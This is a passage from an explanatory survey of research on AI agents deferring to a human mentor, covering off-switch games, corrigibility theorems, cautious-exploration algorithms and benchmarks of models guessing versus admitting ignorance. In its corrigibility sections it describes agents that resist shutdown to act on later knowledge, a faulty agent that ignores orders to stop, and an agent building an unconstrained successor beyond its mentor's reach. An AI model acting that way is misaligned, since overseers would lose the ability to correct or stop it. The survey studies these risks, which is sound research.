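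They prove that this agent must be cautious from the start. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose some states are so far from home that the average distance is infinite, and the reward for acting is 1 − L × distance. An agent that always acts in the first step then has an infinite expected loss, however well it does afterwards.

But caution can't always help. Suppose the agent faces Heaven or Hell again, but can safely abstain and earn nothing. It has 1,000 steps, every state is 1,000 units from home, and L is 1. Acting either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, and the agent can find out which only by acting. If it acts even once, it loses 999 in the bad case, but if it never acts, it misses out on 1,000 in the good case. The same argument works for any number of steps, so no method can guarantee sublinear regret here.

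Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that never acts when the state is far from home. For T steps, the limit is a distance of about ln T, or 14 for a million steps. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and acts in each one until the average reward there is clearly negative. If the states come independently from one fixed distribution, the regret is at most of order

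T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The last term is the regret from abstaining on every distant state, including those where acting would have been good. The bound is sublinear, but it is not useful early on. Ignoring constants, if each state is described by one number, the first term alone is larger than T until about 25 million steps, so until then the bound is no better than the regret from always abstaining.

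The algorithm must be given the amount of noise, the number of steps and L in advance. It also makes some mistakes on purpose to learn where to stop acting, and each can cause a loss of up to about L × ln T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, since a long enough run could always make up for it. But a company bankrupted by one payment can't keep operating to recover the loss. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling such cases as traps that the agent can never leave, which their guarantee doesn't cover.

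## Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, a Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it to a *posterior* as evidence comes in. It can use these beliefs to estimate how much the bookkeeper's answer would help, so it needs no measure of distance between invoices. But its guarantees depend on what the prior contains.

### The value of deferring

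Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants to maximise U but doesn't know its value, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows U and permits the action only if U is at least 0. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, deferring gains

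E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the invoice agent proposes an unusual payment worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 6 more, because the bookkeeper blocks the payment if it is harmful. If the human never errs and asking carries no penalty, deferring is never worth less on average than acting.

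It does shrink as the agent becomes more certain:

| Chance that the payment is harmful | Acting | Deferring | Gain | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the bookkeeper is equally likely to block a good payment and to permit a harmful one. If she errs more often than the column allows, the agent does better by acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot keeps its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any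 pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a developer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then achieve little. The loss from too much uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

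### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files, and the user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the user knows the version, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

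| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the user's best policy is to permit the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent runs old code without asking and defers only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75, so the best agent sometimes does not defer, even though the human is perfectly rational.

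Better communication can fix this. If the agent can tell the user which kind of code it has, she can make the right decision every time, and always deferring is worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best agent defer less.

### When the agent's model of the human is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses the orders it receives to infer what the human wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proves that with a correct model, this robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. But in simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including things the human didn't care about made the robot more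 obedient and hurt its performance much less than leaving things out.

Suppose the invoice agent's model of the bookkeeper covers late fees and discounts but not fraud. If she tells it to hold a payment that is due today, the agent can only interpret the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders, fits its model to each one separately, and checks whether the fitted model would have chosen the ordered action. If it often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

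A bug that corrupts an agent's beliefs can do more damage than a gap in them. In Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent believe that the first action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain, but every value it considers possible is higher than 1, so no order can persuade it to choose the alternative. It therefore causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the best possible gain of 2.

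An off switch doesn't help if the faulty agent decides whether to obey it. Hard-coding the shutdown raises the average result to 0.9, unless the agent finds a way to avoid the situations where the switch works.

Learning can also remove the incentive to defer. *Fully updated deference* describes an agent that has learned all it can about what humans want and so gains nothing more from their decisions. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its better knowledge later. This is a problem if its prior is wrong, because more learning may not correct the agent and people need the off switch most in that case.

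### Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent that makes many decisions also has to avoid *traps*, states like Hell that permanently reduce what it can earn. Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for this problem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can earn in the long run, and she must take the best long-run action with probability greater than some small ε. For ε = 0.1, a bookkeeper would qualify if she found the best way to handle any given invoice just over 10% of the time, as long as her other choices did no permanent harm.

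The agent repeats these steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs.
2. For a fixed period, it follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the mentor act.
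4. It updates its beliefs after every observation and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

Each request gives the agent evidence about which hypotheses are true. Suppose one hypothesis implies that paying early is best and that the bookkeeper does so at least 10% of the time, while another implies that she never does. The second is ruled out if she pays early, and the first becomes less probable each time she doesn't. The number of requests therefore depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

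Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to outperform its mentor. If it plans about H steps ahead, its total regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and it makes on the order of H^(1/4) requests. Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000 and about 32 requests.

But the omitted factors grow at least as fast as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 28 million steps, even if every other constant is 1. The developer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

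### Judging plans by the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world models, such as one for every world that a computer program could simulate. The agent ranks these models by posterior probability and takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models.

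For example, an email gives new bank details for a supplier. Rewards range from 0 to 1:

| World model | Posterior | Pay the new account | Phone the supplier first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is genuine | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The email contains a typing error | 7% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The email is a fraud | 3% | 0 | 0.7 |

On average, paying is worth 0.87. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two worlds, in which paying is worth at least 0.8, so it pays. With β = 0.98, it considers all three, and paying is worth 0 in the third, so it phones the supplier.

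To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posterior and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They give no rate for either. The guarantee compares the agent's and mentor's prospects from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in Hell would satisfy it. A separate theorem about *unprecedented events* addresses this weakness.

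An event here is a condition on the record of everything the agent has seen and done, including its latest action, such as "the agent has just paid an account that it first saw in an email". The event is unprecedented if neither the agent nor the mentor has made it happen before. A program must be able to recognise the event within a set amount of time and memory, but the designers don't have to think of it themselves.

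For any such event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, except when the mentor picks the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world. The proof also uses a second world, identical to the true one except that all rewards are zero forever once the event has happened, and c is the second world's prior weight divided by w.

Until the event happens, the true world and its twin predict the same observations, so evidence cannot make the twin less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin among the worlds it considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

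The required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) gets a similar effect with a simpler agent, which maximises ordinary expected reward. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can raise its reward only slightly but, under its beliefs, could bring a reward of −L.

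The agent yields to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below. (This is a weighted average of later rewards, in which sooner ones count more.) Suppose the agent gives probability q to receiving −L forever from now on. Its expected reward is then at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 999, it must yield once q reaches 0.2%. Each such request lasts one step, after which the agent checks again.

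The agent also hands over at random, so that it can learn from mentors who know better strategies. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Each of these handovers lasts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later compared with a reward now. A γ of 0.9 means that the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100. The share of time that mentors spend in control because of random handovers falls slowly:

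| Step | Chance of a random handover | Mentor's share of steps, γ = 0.9 | Mentor's share of steps, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 19% | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 3.3% | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors in each situation. It limits how often the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below that mentor's. For any ε above zero, the number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ignoring constants, and with ε close to zero, this is about 10,000 of the first million steps. Like Cohen and Hutter's result, the theorem compares the agent and mentors from the agent's current situation, so it too needs a safety theorem to show that the agent avoids Hell.

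### Simple new events

The safety theorem uses a prior over all computer programs that could simulate a world. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise some event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

then the agent's own policy never triggers that event until a mentor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the event.

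The proof again uses worlds that turn bad when the event happens. A program that simulates an ordinary world and also checks for the event needs about K extra bits, so it has roughly 2^(−K) times the weight. When the event first happens, past experience gives the agent no reason to doubt this program's prediction that the reward will be −L forever. If L is large enough to offset the program's low weight, this prediction lowers the expected reward to −1 or below. The agent foresees this and avoids any action that would trigger the event.

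Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on the weight of the true world. A larger L also raises the number of times mentors must cause the event before the agent's own policy can. If L is a thousand times the required minimum, that number is 36.

But a larger L weakens the capability guarantee. One term in the full bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and the bound is useless while this term exceeds T. For L = 999, that lasts until T is about 2 × 10²⁰. An event that takes 20 bits to describe, less than three characters of ordinary text, requires an L of at least a million even if C is zero, which makes the bound useless for the first 3 × 10³⁸ steps. Real performance could be far better than this worst case, but no experiment has yet measured the trade-off.

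The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so a mentor may have to handle the first invoice in a new currency, and the agent may never achieve results that no mentor can. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might create a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then takes over from the original agent may have no way to stop the successor.

### If the prior leaves out the truth

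Kosoy's theorem, Cohen and Hutter's theorems and the Golden Handcuffs capability theorem all require a prior that gives the true world positive weight. If that weight is zero, no evidence can raise it. Carey's agent fails this way because the sign error excludes the action's true value from the values the agent considers possible.

An agent can't avoid the problem by starting without assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. After three observations, 19¹⁶ rules still fit, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible outputs for each unseen input. Unless the agent has a reason to favour some of these rules, it has learned nothing about the next case. Success on earlier problems doesn't help, because the agent would still need a reason to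 expect the next problem to be similar.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a prior over all programs, which contains the truth as long as some program could simulate the world. With this prior, the Golden Handcuffs safety theorem holds even if no program could, because its proof never uses the true world's weight. The agent would still avoid simple new events, but it might keep asking for help forever. When the truth is in the prior and rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which low expected reward makes the agent yield is at most

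L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ),

where w is again the weight of the true world. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 1/1,000, this is about 690,000 steps over the agent's whole lifetime. If w is zero, the bound is infinite. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, safety itself depends on w, so that guarantee disappears as well.

A developer who uses a smaller prior needs to include the bad twins in it as well as the true world. If no model in the prior predicts disaster after a certain kind of payment, the agent has no reason to avoid such payments.

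### If the agent can't compute its posterior

A prior over all programs makes it much more likely that the truth is included, but no computer can calculate the resulting posterior exactly. Cohen and Hutter can restrict the prior to programs with limited time and memory, which makes approximation possible but still extremely slow. Kosoy's finite list is easier to handle, but the regret bound worsens quickly as the list grows. Neural networks may approximate the universal prior, as Ebtekar and Cohen suggest, but the theorems don't cover such approximations. (Logical induction gives guarantees for a reasoner with limited computing time, but those don't cover deferring to a mentor.)

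Even the simple argument for deferring depends on correct updating. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) compares the argument to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. In general, both exact updating and approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy are intractable. Neth argues that an agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. An agent that is especially averse to bad outcomes may also refuse it, because the information could be misleading.

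The benefit of asking first can be very small. Neth describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The value of booking it is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears more than about 1.2% of the user's answers, it does better not to ask.

Kosoy's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent have programs that force a handover to the mentor under certain conditions, so they don't need an incentive to ask. With an approximate posterior, the programs would still force handovers, but possibly at the wrong times.

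### If the mentor is unsafe

Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it. Suppose the bookkeeper pays one in ten thousand fraudulent email requests. A correct hypothesis about her then gives such payments a positive probability, so they pass the safety check. The agent may then make them whenever they look best, which can be far more often than she does.

For the other two agents, the mentor's first mistake sets a precedent. After that, the basic guarantee no longer rules out the agent repeating it, although a larger L can delay this. The guarantee still covers simple disasters that no mentor has caused.

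The mentor only has to avoid disasters while she is in control; she doesn't have to recognise a dangerous plan made by the agent. But avoiding disasters may still be hard if she takes over partway through something the agent started, in a situation she would never have entered herself. Ebtekar and Cohen call for more research on whether mentors can act safely in such conditions.

### Priors compared with distances

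Plaut and colleagues replace the prior with a distance oracle, a class of mentor policies and local generalization. For a run or horizon of T steps, the guarantees compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Method | What the agent needs in advance | When it asks | Performance guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Some remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action | Regret of T^(3/4) against the best policy |
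| Cohen and Hutter | A prior over worlds and mentors that includes the truth | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case, or every plan's worst case is zero | Eventually at least as good as the mentor, no rate |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A prior over all programs | Expected reward is −1 or lower, or at random | Clearly worse than the best mentor on fewer than about T^(2/3) steps |
| Plaut and colleagues | Exact distances and a simple enough class of mentor policies | The mentor never did the same in a similar state, or at random | Regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the mentor, for n numbers per state |

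When each state is described by a single number, the regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent grows at the same rate as that of Kosoy's agent. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to ask far more questions as the description of each state gets longer, while Kosoy's has to ask more as the list of hypotheses gets longer. Kosoy's agent can also outperform a mediocre mentor in the long run, but only in a world with finitely many states.

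Assuming that similar cases are alike is also a starting assumption of the kind Ebtekar and colleagues consider unavoidable. But a developer can partly check it, for example by looking at whether the bookkeeper has treated similar invoices alike, whereas nobody can check in this way whether a list of hypotheses includes the truth.

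## Do current AI agents ask when they should?

Guarantees about asking for help are of little use if an agent's confidence is not reliably lower when it is wrong, or if the helper is often wrong too. In 2026, researchers found signs of both problems. They also found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of admitting they don't know.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

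Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models. A model can answer or say that it doesn't know. The test's *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

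The formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. At the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

A year later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

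A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily know more. The results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
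|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It is a better choice than Carbon if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a worse choice if the harm is greater. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, the two models score equally at a confidence threshold of about 75%.

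The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the previous version of the test. The rate fell to 4% when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from different versions can't be compared.

### Why this is not calibration error

The test doesn't record the agent's confidence, so it can't show whether confidence matches accuracy. Suppose the invoice agent is perfectly calibrated. It gives 90% confidence on 60 invoices and is right on 54, and gives 50% on another 40 and is right on 20. If it books all 100, it makes 26 mistakes and its hallucination rate is 100%, because all 26 responses that aren't right are wrong answers rather than abstentions. If it says "I don't know" on the 40 uncertain invoices, the rate falls to 6/46, or 13%. Its confidence is the same in both cases, and only its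 rule for when to answer has changed.

The hallucination rate is closer to a measure of missed requests, but it understates them when an agent is too cautious. If the bookkeeper is always right, help would improve the outcome on 26 of the 100 invoices. The cautious agent misses six of those, or 23%. Its hallucination rate is only 13% because the denominator also includes the 20 invoices that it passed on but would have got right. An agent can therefore lower its rate by making more needless requests.

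Argon may have skipped some questions that it would have got right. On the earlier version, it answered 50% of questions correctly, five percentage points fewer than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the lower score could also mean that Argon knows less, since the published figures don't show how it would have done on the questions it skipped.

### Confidence in bets and percentages

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured models' confidence directly and then tested whether they act on it. The benchmark covers 16 models from eight developers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and several versions of Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary model. All 16 are older than the models in the table above. Liu and colleagues describe earlier studies as divided, with some finding behaviour that resembles metacognition and others concluding that models are far from giving useful confidence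 judgments.

MIRROR has four levels, each of which requires more of the model:

| Level | What Wang tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | Does confidence match accuracy on questions in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and logic? | ECE between 0.08 and 0.53 |
| Transfer | Is a model more confident on tasks that indirectly need a skill it is good at? | Average correlations between 0.02 and 0.18 |
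| Two subjects | Can it predict its success on tasks that combine two skills? | Average confidence above 73%, accuracy below 54% |
| Action | Does it pass on work in subjects where it is weak? | It went ahead and was wrong on 60% of such work |

The ECE figures may overstate the problem. Wang derived confidence from bets of 1 to 10 points, which the model gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. With a probability p of being right, a bet of w points earns (2p − 1)w on average, so the best bet is 10 whenever p is above 50%. A model that knows it has a 70% chance should therefore bet the maximum. Wang's calculation treats that as 100% confidence, an error of 30 points. (Wang acknowledges that the bets are not a proper scoring rule.)

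The results for two subjects don't have this flaw, because the models stated a percentage. All 16 were overconfident, by about 20 points or more on average.

Wang also cites a "MIRROR gap" as a sign of overconfidence. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and when it answers freely, so it can't be negative, and its calculation uses no confidence figures. A positive gap for every model therefore shows little about overconfidence.

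### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

To test how models act, Wang wrote 597 tasks, each with two parts that need different skills. The model could do each part itself, use a tool or pass it on. Wang counted a subject as weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below that model's own median. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model did alone and got wrong. It ranged from 39% for DeepSeek-R1 to over 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

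Wang then gave the models more and more support. First they saw their own scores by subject. Next they also got instructions on how to use the scores. Finally, a separate program took over the decision and passed on work in weak subjects. The first column below is an average over all 16 models and the others over 11:

| Support | Confident failure rate | Parts done alone | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
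| None | 60.0% | 89.8% | 36% |
| Own scores | 60.5% | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores and instructions | 51.4% | 76.5% | 38% |
| Separate program decides | 14.3% | 45.7% | 46% |

Showing models their scores did not change how often they failed. Instructions helped somewhat, and the separate program helped far more. Wang concludes that the models' problem is control rather than monitoring: they can partly identify their weaknesses but don't act on that information.

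The confident failure rate in the last row overstates the improvement, though. It counts only weak subjects, and the program hands exactly those over for help, so the rate has to fall. An agent that always asked for help would score 0%. The last column is a fairer test. With the program deciding when to ask, the models were right on 46% of the work they kept, up from 36%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Of the cases the program handed over, 38.7% were needless requests, because the model had got them right alone.

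Another of Wang's comparisons suggests that monitoring was also poor. When the program picked individual cases by the model's confidence instead of by subject, while still passing on 48.4% of the work, confident failures fell by 49.8%. Passing on the same share at random would have cut them by about 48.4%. Agreement among answers cut them by 48.9%, and recalibrated confidence by 52.1%. A cut-off in the style of conformal prediction cut them by 93.8%, but it also passed on 93.8% of the work. These signals therefore had almost no power to pick out the cases the models would get wrong. This fits the support-seeking experiments by Kiyani and colleagues, in which several models chose when to ask no better than chance.

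A developer can still use the subject scores, because they come from checked answers rather than the model's own judgment. Using them is much like setting separate cut-offs for domestic and foreign invoices, and it works only while the agent's strengths stay the same.

Most of the 15 models tested also learned little from feedback. After Wang told them how they had done in a subject, they hardly changed their bets on related questions. Methods that adjust after every outcome don't need the model to learn from feedback, since a separate program can record the outcomes and move the cut-off.

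The exact failure rates are less certain than the overall pattern. When Wang allowed some randomness in the models' wording, Mistral Large's confident failure rate fell from 91% to 26% on a smaller set of tasks. Technical failures left many responses missing. If these count as wrong answers, the separate program cuts confident failures by about 56% instead of 73%. Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures, but they got nearly all of the underlying questions right, so they had few occasions to ask for help.

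### Filtering uncertain function calls

When an agent sends a payment or looks up a record, its language model writes a *function call*, which names a tool and the inputs to give it. A wrong call can do damage before anyone sees it. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, propose scoring calls by

(right calls − wrong calls) / all cases,

where "I don't know" counts as zero. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a confidence threshold of 50%. The penalty is the same for paying a fraudster as for looking up the wrong date, but Broecker and colleagues let developers change it.

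Their filter has the agent write the same call several times and measures how much the versions differ. As evidence, it can use the text of the calls, the token probabilities and the model's internal activations. A classifier trained on labelled examples then estimates the probability that all the versions are right. If that probability is too low, the filter replaces the call with "I don't know".

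To get enough training examples, the researchers took existing function calls and had GPT-4.1 mini write new user questions that would lead to them. They tested the filter on three small models of about three to four billion parameters. These are some of the scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Test | No filter | Text only | Text and token probabilities | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen, varied function calls | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
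| Single Python functions | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| No available function fits | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| Single Java functions | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.000 | −0.010 |

If every unfiltered call was either right or wrong, a score of 0.342 means that 67% were right. A perfect filter would block all the wrong calls and none of the right ones, raising the score to 0.671. The real filter achieved about 60% of that gain on APIGen, but less than a quarter of the possible gain on Python functions. Adding activations to token probabilities helped little, so developers who can't see inside the model they use lose little by going without them. A filter that used only text lowered the Python score.

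A filter trained on one model worked nearly as well on another, so a developer may not need new labels for every model. But like other methods based on agreement, it is likely to miss a mistake that the agent makes the same way every time.

Broecker and colleagues chose the filter's cut-off by maximising the score on the training examples, so the cut-off has no guarantee. A developer could add one by using Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound to choose the cut-off on held-out calls. Those calls would have to come from real users, because questions written by GPT-4.1 mini may not resemble the ones users ask.

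### Helpers who are wrong, hurried or late

Most of the proofs assume that the helper is reliable and responds quickly. Many of the experiments used simulated helpers or answer keys, so they show little about how people respond.

Wang's results suggest how much this can matter. In a set of constructed workplace tasks, including supply-chain work and fraud screening, the helpers gave the right answer in only 50.2% of 540 cases passed on to them. People were right in 49.1% of their cases and tools in 52.0%. Wang then calculated the share of all work that would end up right at several levels of helper accuracy, with the separate program passing on about half of it:

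| Helper's accuracy | Right without the program | Right with the program | Requests per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 47% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 37% | 62% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 37% | 72% | 1.4 |

Handing work to a helper who is right only half the time still improves results, because the models were wrong so often. The same helper could make results worse for an agent that is right more than half the time.

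The basic rule for when to ask treats the helper's accuracy as fixed, but it may fall if she gets too many questions. Suppose the bookkeeper is right 95% of the time when she gets a few questions a day and 85% when she gets a hundred. If a question costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90% in the first case and below 80% in the second. An agent that ignores this will ask too much, which tires her further.

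Approval by habit is harder to notice. If the agent sends her 100 payments for approval, two of them fraudulent, and she approves them all without looking, she is right 98% of the time but has prevented no fraud. The relevant measure is her accuracy on the cases where the agent is wrong. A developer can test this by occasionally including a payment known to be bad. A careless approval can also set a precedent for agents that learn from a mentor.

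An agent's stated confidence may help a reviewer decide what to check closely. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a model's accuracy better when its stated confidence was informative. But if the agent reports 95% confidence that a fraudulent payment is legitimate, the reviewer may check that payment less closely.

A late answer adds to the cost of asking. If waiting for the bookkeeper leads to a $20 late fee, a $5 question costs $25, and the cut-off falls from 90% to 70%. Tests can easily miss this cost. Wang estimates that passing on half of the work raises the average time per task from 10.3 to 10.4 seconds, but the bookkeeper needs about a minute to answer one question, even if she is at her desk.
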